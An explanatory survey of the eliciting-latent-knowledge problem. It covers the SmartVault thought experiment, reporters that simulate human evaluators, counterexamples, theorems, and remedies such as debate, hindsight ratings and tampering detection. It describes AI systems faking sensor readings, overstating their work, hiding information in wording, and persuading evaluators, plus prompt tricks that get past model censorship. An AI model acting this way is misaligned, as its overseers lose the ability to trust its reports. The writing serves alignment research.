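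Human ratings may not be the cause of any of this. A model that has learned to satisfy a weak automatic grader may describe its work just as favourably to a person. It could also have learned to overstate its work from the text it was first trained on, since people do this too. Testing these explanations would require training the same model with and without human ratings and comparing how often each version overclaims, which none of these reports does.

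## The diamond vault and the problem of asking an AI what it knows

The researchers who studied faulty programs and failed bookings could find out the truth another way, such as by running the full set of tests. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case in which nobody can. The paper is a thought experiment about the worst case, so it can show that a way of training an AI might fail, but not how likely the failure is.

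### A vault that plans by video

The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators (the devices it can operate). The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate all this equipment well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates it.

1. A predictor, which has learned to forecast video, receives the camera's footage so far and one possible sequence of actions.
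2. It forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions.
3. A second model, which has learned from people's judgments of such forecasts, scores how good the video would look to them.
4. A search procedure repeats this for many sequences of actions, and the vault carries out the one with the best score.

The second model does the job of a reward model in RLHF. People can follow some of the simpler plans from start to finish, but most plans are far too complicated, so people judge them by their videos. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the video would still look fine.

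Like the false grasp, such a plan can score higher than an honest one because honest attempts sometimes visibly fail. If the best honest plan keeps the diamond safe 95% of the time, people approve of its video 95% of the time. They approve every time when a plan feeds the camera a recording of the untouched diamond, so the search picks that plan.

A more thorough search is more likely to find a plan that fakes the video. If one plan in a million does this, a search through 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a search through ten million will almost certainly find one.

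### Why not add more cameras?

A second camera would probably have exposed the false grasp because the robot hand could not affect it, but the vault's AI can affect its cameras. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors but would not rely on them, because extra sensors may stop helping once an AI can plan well enough to get around them all, and nobody can be sure in advance when that will happen. They also consider the arrangement dangerous in itself, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

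The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers several cleverer versions of the idea. In one, the owner installs secret sensors and shows their readings only to the evaluators. But a capable AI might notice the sensors, or guess their positions from the owner's past habits, and then work out what people would conclude from the full set of readings.

The owner could also wait until the AI has acted and then run an experiment, such as building an X-ray machine to see whether the room is empty. This fails if the AI has also tampered with whatever records the result. In an extreme case, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with imitations that respond correctly to any test, so that breaking an imitation egg produces the expected sound and what looks like yolk.

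If another AI designs the experiment, it could propose one that creates false signs of tampering in an untouched vault. The owner might therefore count a vault as suspicious only if a short series of actions can reveal a problem. The Center gives a counterexample in which 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes only 10 to undo, so the test detects it. An attempt of 3,100 steps takes 300 to undo, more than the 200 needed for a simple attempt on an untouched vault, so the vault with the most tampering would look safer than the untouched one.

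The Center claims only that these failures are possible and doesn't estimate their probability. Some of them require an AI far more capable than any that exists, and adding sensors is still a good defence against weaker systems. Developers could also decline to build systems that choose plans people can't understand. Christiano and colleagues worry that if such systems are very effective, somebody will deploy them anyway.

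### Asking the predictor

Christiano and colleagues propose a way out that uses the predictor. To forecast the false picture correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so its calculations contain information about it somewhere. They call this information latent knowledge, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't formally define knowledge and focuses on clear cases instead. In a clear case, the question is about something concrete in the outside world, the AI can work out what the words mean, and its predictions succeed because part of its calculation tracks the fact in question.

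By this standard, "Does the video show what is really happening?" is a better question than "Where is the diamond?" A predictor that forecasts a looped recording has to represent the loop, but it may not need to represent where the diamond goes afterwards, since nothing on the film depends on it. If the evaluators can learn that the video doesn't show what is really happening, they can reject the plan without knowing where the diamond is or how the tampering works.

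To get such answers, Christiano and colleagues propose adding a "reporter", a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. A solution must leave the predictor about as fast and accurate as before, without requiring much more computation for training, or developers would be tempted to use a system without a reporter. The reporter must also never give an answer when the AI clearly knows a better one.

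Developers can train the reporter only on easy cases, because they don't know the right answers to the hard ones. For example, they could have a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering it attempted would be obvious on film. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones correctly.

### Two reporters with the same training record

That hope fails if the reporter learns something else that works equally well on the easy questions. Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters.

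The direct translator reports what the predictor's own model of the world contains. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of places such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's model and names the place that contains that point.

The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

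To make the comparison precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts and probabilities with arrows showing which facts depend on others. The translator converts the values in the predictor's network into values in the person's network. The simulator puts the video into the person's network and fills in the rest as the person would. Real AI systems are messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a good method should at least work in this simple case.

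Suppose the evaluators ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | The theft | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | A photograph with visible edges | No | No | No |
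| A thief replaces the camera's signal with a perfect fake, then takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The first three cases can appear in training with correct labels. Both reporters get all three right, so adding any number of similar cases would not distinguish them. They differ only in the fourth case, which is the one the owner needs a reporter for. If training has produced the simulator, a plan that fools people will also get a reassuring report, and the owner still has the original problem.

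A chatbot could have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a language model that gives whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe, including "yes" when asked whether it is now completely honest.

### Why labelling mistakes favour the simulator

Suppose the fourth case gets into the training data by accident. The evaluator sees the diamond on the film and labels the answer "yes". The simulator also answers "yes", but the translator honestly answers "no", which training counts as an error. If this happens in 10 of 10,000 examples, the translator scores 99.9% and the simulator 100%. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator is in a sense the correct model of the data, because human judgment produced the labels.

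Only predictable mistakes have this effect, since random ones cost both reporters the same number of points.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think mistakes are the more manageable part of the problem. If some other feature of training favours the translator, it can outweigh a small number of bad labels. If the reporter needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be good enough. If it needs a billion examples without a single mistake, the rate would have to fall to about one in a billion. A second AI could point out how the evaluator might be wrong, and developers could recheck or discard the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter.

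They also suggest a more forgiving score, which penalises an answer only if the evaluator is confident that another answer is better. This would protect an honest answer when the evaluator is unsure. In the fourth case the evaluator is sure the diamond is there, so the score wouldn't help unless somebody raised a doubt. By their account, Yudkowsky was tentatively optimistic about handling such errors in the AI of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful systems.

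### Builder and breaker

Even perfect labels don't favour either reporter, so Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would favour the translator. They do this through a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either argue that the situation makes no sense or propose another method.

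The breaker's situation must be possible but needn't be likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear that methods that work for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop new ones. The standard also saves time, since they can test many methods on paper in the time it would take to build one.

Some proposals aim to improve the data. The builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and believes the video. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the translator gives the right one.

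The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This simulator matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does. Later the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The translator reports the attack, but the simulator doesn't.

The builder then proposes AI assistants that do research and teach people what they find, so that the operator can use the new knowledge too. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a neural network that makes up most of its training, may discover some things with far fewer resources than any process people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds might take much less compute than training one that can also explain why. With a fixed amount of compute, the predictor could learn things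 that the assistants never discover. However good the labelling process is, a reporter that simulates the whole process, including its limits, fits the labels as well as the translator does.

The builder therefore tries penalties based on how the reporter works. Penalising complexity should favour a translator over a simulator, because a simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, which sounds complicated, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary.

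The breaker points out that the translator can be longer than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. Imaginary inhabitants see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and infer from these counts that objects are moving about. The predictor tracks every cell. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each type of object, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. The simulator needs only the inhabitants' rules about how objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the penalty favours the simulator.

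The builder also proposes penalising reporters that depend on the later stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor should calculate that a thief has taken the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show afterwards. A translator can answer from the earlier stage, whereas a simulator needs the predicted video.

This time the breaker describes a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict the human's belief therefore finishes before the translator. If that shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty will favor the reporter that uses it.

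The counterexamples show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, though any of them might still work in an ordinary training run. Some were harder to defeat than others. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever set of questions on which the simulator would need much more computation than the translator. They call their argument against checking the reporter's answers for consistency "very far from watertight". Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In a later post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a pathological example may interest only theorists, and that it leaves open how to measure failures in practice.

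### What the 2022 prize produced

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center then offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for training methods that survived every counterexample published so far. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as it forced anyone looking for a counterexample to assume something new about the world. The Center suspected that better data alone would never be enough and that a solution would have to account for the AI's internal structure.

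The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals. Of these, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize, and most of the entries explored ideas that the Center had already considered. The Center gave a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

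One example is the continuity proposal, in which training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. In one scenario, a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long each time after that. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the film. The simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and reports that all is well on the tenth, although almost nothing in the room has changed between the ninth and the tenth. The translator's answers hardly change.

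This penalty works only if similar internal states represent similar situations. A predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. An honest translator would then have to change its answer abruptly, and the penalty could be larger for it than for the simulator.

Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers helped a second AI perform some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Answers about what really happened should be more useful for this than answers about what people would believe. But a bad reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. If training limits the wording, the reporter could still encode the information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

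A third proposal was to begin with a very simple predictor, for which translation is easy, and update the reporter as the predictor gradually becomes more powerful. The Center relates this to a common view among AI researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops a new way of making forecasts alongside the old one. The reporter then needs to learn to translate the new method too, and adding a simulator for that part could be easier. The resulting reporter might be honest about some things and tell people what they expect to hear about others.

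In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center later proposed a different approach, which is to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a safe diamond, then test whether that reason still applies to each new plan.

### Two theorems about learning to simulate the evaluator

In 2026 Friedl and colleagues formalized the argument using a causal influence diagram, a network whose nodes represent facts about the world, the AI's decisions, and its reward. Let Y be the fact the question is about, D the AI's answer, and E the evaluator's best guess about Y. The AI receives a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. When the evaluator can't observe Y, the reward depends on Y only through the evidence that reaches the evaluator.

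An answer D is truthful if it equals the true value Y, and honest if it is the value of Y that the AI considers most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest but wrong call. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable AI's answer is truthful exactly when it is honest, provided its observations are enough to settle the question. Rewarding such an AI for truthful answers therefore also rewards honesty.

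Real evaluators can reward only what they take to be the truth. Their mistakes are learnable if, in some training situation, the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the fact. With x for everything the AI observes, the condition is

argmax P(E = y | x) ≠ argmax P(Y = y | x)

where argmax picks out the value of y with the highest probability. The first theorem states that if evaluators make learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it simulates the evaluator. "Robustly capable" means that the agent's policy earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation considered, including unusual ones.

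Suppose the vault's AI has evidence that makes it 90% sure the diamond is gone, but the film is so convincing that the evaluator has an 80% chance of believing the diamond is there. "Gone" earns an average reward of 0.2 and "still there" earns 0.8, so an agent that maximises its reward will answer "still there".

Now suppose that the evaluator usually judges correctly but randomly presses the wrong button 30% of the time. The probability of a recorded "gone" verdict is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the honest answer still earns more despite these errors. The theorem therefore applies to evaluators who are biased, not merely careless.

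The proof is short. The reward is highest when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's, so an agent with the highest possible reward must match the evaluator. This conclusion holds only where the agent is optimal. An agent that earns the highest reward everywhere simulates the evaluator everywhere, while one that does so only in training must repeat the evaluator's mistakes from training but might still be honest about other things.

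The second theorem concerns evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce a simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. While the evaluator is always right, the same policies are best for both goals, so the training data doesn't distinguish them. In a new situation where the evaluator is wrong, the goals require different answers.

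Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples and gets every one right. The AI could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. We can tell which it learned only when it judges code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The word "may" is essential to the second theorem. Friedl and colleagues call it an impossibility result, but it rules out only the certainty of getting an honest agent. Under the theorem, a method could still produce one nearly every time. The theorem also covers only methods that are indifferent between the agents. A method that examined the AI's internal calculations, as experiments on reading a model's knowledge do, might not be indifferent.

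Both theorems assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables and use the same words for them. Christiano and colleagues saw a mismatch between human and AI concepts as a central part of the problem, but the theorems show that trouble can arise without one. If the mismatch is severe, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer. The first theorem also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the AI's reward. This is reasonable while the reporter is being trained, but less so once the vault acts on its reports.

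### Is real training indifferent?

An obvious objection is that real training favors some rules over others, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the hopeful version of this argument. If a model is already good at telling what is true, "say what is true" may be the simplest rule that roughly fits the ratings, and the model may learn it even though some ratings are wrong.

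They cite experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model often ends up more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have copied all the teacher's mistakes. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because a student that doesn't copy predictable mistakes isn't earning the highest possible reward. But it suggests that the theorem's perfectly optimised agent is a poor description of the models that training produces.

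The student still copies some of its teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a gap remains between students of weak teachers and models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when conditions change. Harris and colleagues expect models to learn errors that follow a simple pattern. "Agree with the user" is an easy rule to learn, and it correctly predicts many human ratings.

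Simplicity could also favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues note that a good predictor probably already contains a model of human behaviour, and the reporter may be able to reuse it. This seems especially relevant to language models, which learn to predict what people would say from enormous amounts of human writing.

The reply to the objection is therefore that training probably favours one agent over the other, but nobody knows which. Friedl and colleagues build this into their definition, which counts a method as indifferent if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either agent. Because the definition depends on what developers know, the theorem could stop applying to a method, even if the method stayed the same, once they better understood how models generalise. Christiano didn't think the field had come that far when he rejoined the Center in 2026. In *Returning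 to ARC* he writes that "we have only very crude tools to control how models generalize".

A small experiment by Harris and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, using a reward that often favored accepting wrong answers. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, which the model had never encountered in training. Some entrants in the 2022 contest had proposed much the same approach, training on a series of better and better evaluators and hoping the model would extrapolate to a perfect one.

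Average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for ordinary training on the same kind of reward. But of the nine training runs, which differed only in their random seed, six learned to adjust to the evaluator in the prompt and three kept agreeing with users' wrong answers. Harris and colleagues could tell the runs apart because they knew the correct sums. The owner of the vault could not do this, because the translator and the simulator agree in every case where the owner knows the answer.

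## Ways of helping the evaluator see what really happened

The owner of the vault is in nearly the worst position for an evaluator. Most evaluators could learn more than they do about what a system has done, and the better they judge, the fewer errors training can exploit. Developers can give them better evidence, as OpenAI did by adding white lines to the robot hand's scene. They can also provide an AI assistant that looks for flaws, or try to find out what the model itself has inferred.

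Most researchers have tested these remedies only on ordinary mistakes, which often come with clues, such as an answer that contradicts itself or a date that anyone can look up. When training has shaped a model's outputs to pass a particular check, the clues that this check relies on tend to disappear. For instance, the model that Wen and colleagues trained wrote fewer of the bugs that reviewers look for first. A remedy that works on ordinary mistakes can therefore still fail on outputs that training has made misleading.

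### Waiting for the consequences

A chatbot's advice can influence a rater's guess about how following it will turn out, so *RLHS* proposes asking for the rating after the outcome is known. Real consequences can take months and may hurt people, so the method simulates them. A language model plays the customer, decides what to do with the advice, and works out what would follow. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. The chatbot can still talk a customer into a purchase, but what it says doesn't change the simulated facts, such as whether the product is any good.

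The main test was an online shop. The chatbot could see every product's price and features, while customers could learn them only by asking. Training on immediate ratings made simulated customers more satisfied but left them worse off. In one example, a customer needed 8K resolution, and the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two products had it. The version trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

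Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the person needed, and up to 1 if it had the feature, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
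| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the point when RLHF normally collects ratings, people could not tell the two chatbots apart. This remedy is one of the few that researchers have tried on real people with a model that had learned to mislead during training, although a language model supplied all the training ratings.

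The method works only if the consequences become visible and the simulator predicts them correctly. In the shop, the simulator only had to compare a purchase with a list of features. If it wrongly predicted that a useless food supplement would work, the chatbot couldn't strengthen that error, but training would still reward the chatbot for recommending the supplement. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so this form of hindsight can't reveal that a chatbot talked someone out of a good purchase. In the vault, waiting wouldn't help while the false picture stayed in place.

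### More time for research

When nobody can wait for the outcome, evaluators can at least check the work more thoroughly. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had ten minutes at most. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online, and paid them $17.50 per question. The 48 questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each came with an answer from GPT-4, and participants knew that most, but not all, of the answers were right. Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

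This research barely changed participants' accuracy. They judged 74% of the questions correctly without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. After doing the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The lists should have helped, since experts thought that when GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of its suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But participants had already read an argument for one option before they started, and people tend to favour evidence that confirms what they believe.

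An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people who could question a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything its evaluators know.

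In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a chatbot themselves. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers, which made no clear difference to overall accuracy but helped when the chatbot was wrong. In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer although the chatbot had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The experiments tested only ordinary mistakes, and Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

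### Explanations for and against an answer

Many chatbots already show some account of their reasoning, which might help people spot mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on five groups of 25 high-school graduates, using mathematics and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

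| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. People accepted more answers when they saw the full reasoning or a one-sided argument, but most of the increase came from right answers. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, by about four percentage points. They call false trust in the one-sided group very high, but false trust was highest with no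 explanation.

Evaluators who saw both sides showed the least false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers, which agrees with what Recchia and colleagues found when their chatbot was wrong. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

The ratings of the explanations are more worrying. People called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time, even though a different model wrote the argument after the answer had been given. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time. Training a model to write explanations that people find helpful would therefore partly train it to persuade. Palod and colleagues did not train a model this way. The wrong answers in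 their study were ordinary mistakes, and a model wrote the argument when asked to defend them.

AI evaluators can also err by rejecting correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 4,551 judgments in which language models checked whether work complied with a set of rules, with the evidence of any violation always visible. Elaborate accounts of how the work was done made some models confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models overlook errors. Measuring only how often such a judge is right would not reveal this bias. If the judge were used in training, the bias could teach a model to leave out honest detail about its work.

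### Critics that inherit the fault

An evaluator working alone will miss many objections, so developers can have another model supply them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they read a model's critiques of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) asks people to judge critiques of critiques, on the theory that these are easier to judge than the original work. When people wrote the critiques, judging critiques of critiques was more effective than judging the work directly and took similar time and effort.

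A critic trained on evaluators' approval can inherit the fault it is supposed to correct. Evaluators need a critic because they can't fully check the work, and often they can't check the criticism either. If they accept invented flaws as readily as real ones, training rewards both, and in good work invented flaws are much easier to come up with. The critic then learns to persuade people to reject good work. Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding only criticisms that the evaluator can confirm. For example, it's easy to test whether a program crashes on an empty list, but much harder to test whether an essay's third paragraph is poorly reasoned.

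In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. If one model invents a flaw, the other earns its reward by showing that the flaw isn't real. The method works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

### Debates in front of human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in five experiments with 507 participants. The experiments covered scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false general belief. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also think US policy in the 1970s dealt only with early research into them. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus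 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single model, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant but modest. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, so roughly 15 more of them were right after the debate, and over 40% still chose the false statement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser.

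Combining several judges' votes worked better. In Carro and colleagues' data, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving confident judges more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Voting cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, but it would not correct for a trick that fools most of them.

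Judges' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. Those who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but they made up only 28% of judges. A developer could train only on these confident judgments, but training might then favour whatever makes people feel certain, and confidence might no longer be a sign of accuracy.

AI judges gained less from debate. With no belief planted beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Carro and colleagues also planted true or false beliefs in AI judges and let panels of seven discuss each debate. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer less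 often than a wrong one (11.1% against 27.8%). So letting both sides argue doesn't guarantee that judges reach the right answer, though they seem to do better when they differ from each other.

In the human experiments, Carro and colleagues told one model to defend the false statement but didn't train it to win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives mixed evidence about what training to win might encourage. Models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own earlier answers, which is good news if those answers are usually true. But when they could choose, they tended to pick the side that suited the judge. When the models took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

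### Debate under training pressure

In Kenton and colleagues' ordinary training run, the model learned to fool a weaker AI judge of its solutions to mathematics problems. They also trained debaters with the same kind of problems and the same judge. When a critic argued about each solution before the judge ruled, the judge remained reliable throughout training. The model reached a higher peak accuracy, closing 45% of the ordinary run's shortfall, and kept this advantage through many further training steps.

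This is better evidence than the human experiments that debate can withstand optimisation, but it comes from an AI judge and problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues also found that training the critic is risky. Without constraints on the two players, the critic may itself learn to fool the judge, and so inherit the fault it was meant to expose.

Debate may also work less well as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways to oversee a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

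### Looking for the answer inside the model

Critics and debaters still leave the evaluator dependent on what a model presents. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use the model's internal knowledge instead. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the Christiano group's thought experiment into an experiment researchers could run, using four datasets in which several measurements usually show whether something happened, but can all be wrong at once.

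In one dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and it starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then report the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description, so all three measurements come out positive although the diamond is gone.

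A language model first learns to predict the measurements, like the predictor in the original story. Researchers then try to separate its real successes from the fake ones. During training, they have reliable labels only for simple programs in which tampering can't succeed.

One method uses cases where tampering fooled only some of the measurements. If the hardness is right but the printed description is wrong, something odd has happened, even if nobody knows whether the diamond is still there. A probe can learn to recognise such cases, and may then also recognise cases where the tampering fooled every measurement. Extra sensors are therefore useful even when an AI can fool them all, provided it sometimes fools only some of them, because the probe needs those examples to learn from.

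Four methods clearly beat the simplest ones on the diamond programs. No method came close to perfect on a set of stories about AI systems with profit targets, although a probe trained on the true labels was nearly perfect. The most realistic dataset contained programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong. One was supposed to add two numbers but doubled the first instead, so it passed tests with 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. On this dataset, no method closed much of the gap to a probe trained on the true labels.

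The model was also poor at predicting which tests a program would pass, with an AUROC of 0.77 versus 0.97 for the diamond measurements. Like Wen and colleagues' programming model, it may have had no hidden answer for a probe to find. Roger and colleagues produced the tampering themselves, by hand or by prompting GPT-4, so their results don't show how well the methods would work against tampering that a model learned in training.

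### Asking whether the reason is normal

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center's later approach, tests only whether the diamond appears safe for the normal reason, which is roughly that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. It does not require anyone to find the model's answer to a question.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames of the film. The picture stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The Alignment Research Center thinks it may be fundamentally impossible to steal the diamond while the diamond still appears on film for the normal reason. However, a check for abnormal reasons could raise a false alarm when a harmless plan works in an unfamiliar way.

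When the Center described the plan, it had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. A former member of the Center discusses further obstacles in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the Center's research now has the more basic goal of predicting properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, at least as accurately as by running it many times.

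Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a cruder version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looking for unusual internal activity in models deliberately given quirks. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be good enough where little is at stake.

### Getting censored models to tell the truth

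*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that already gave false answers for commercial and political reasons, because planted flaws may be unusually easy to detect. Chinese developers train their open models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which shows they have the information.

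The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could mention. The most effective method for one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, was further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of facts the model revealed rose from 26% to 73%. This training didn't cover the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the facts.

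Some methods probably work by disrupting the censorship, with little effect on honesty itself. Filling the prompt with earlier questions and answers helped even when they had nothing to do with truthfulness. It also helped to drop the usual chat format and ask the model to continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" answers the question. Both methods worked on much larger models too, including DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the false answers.

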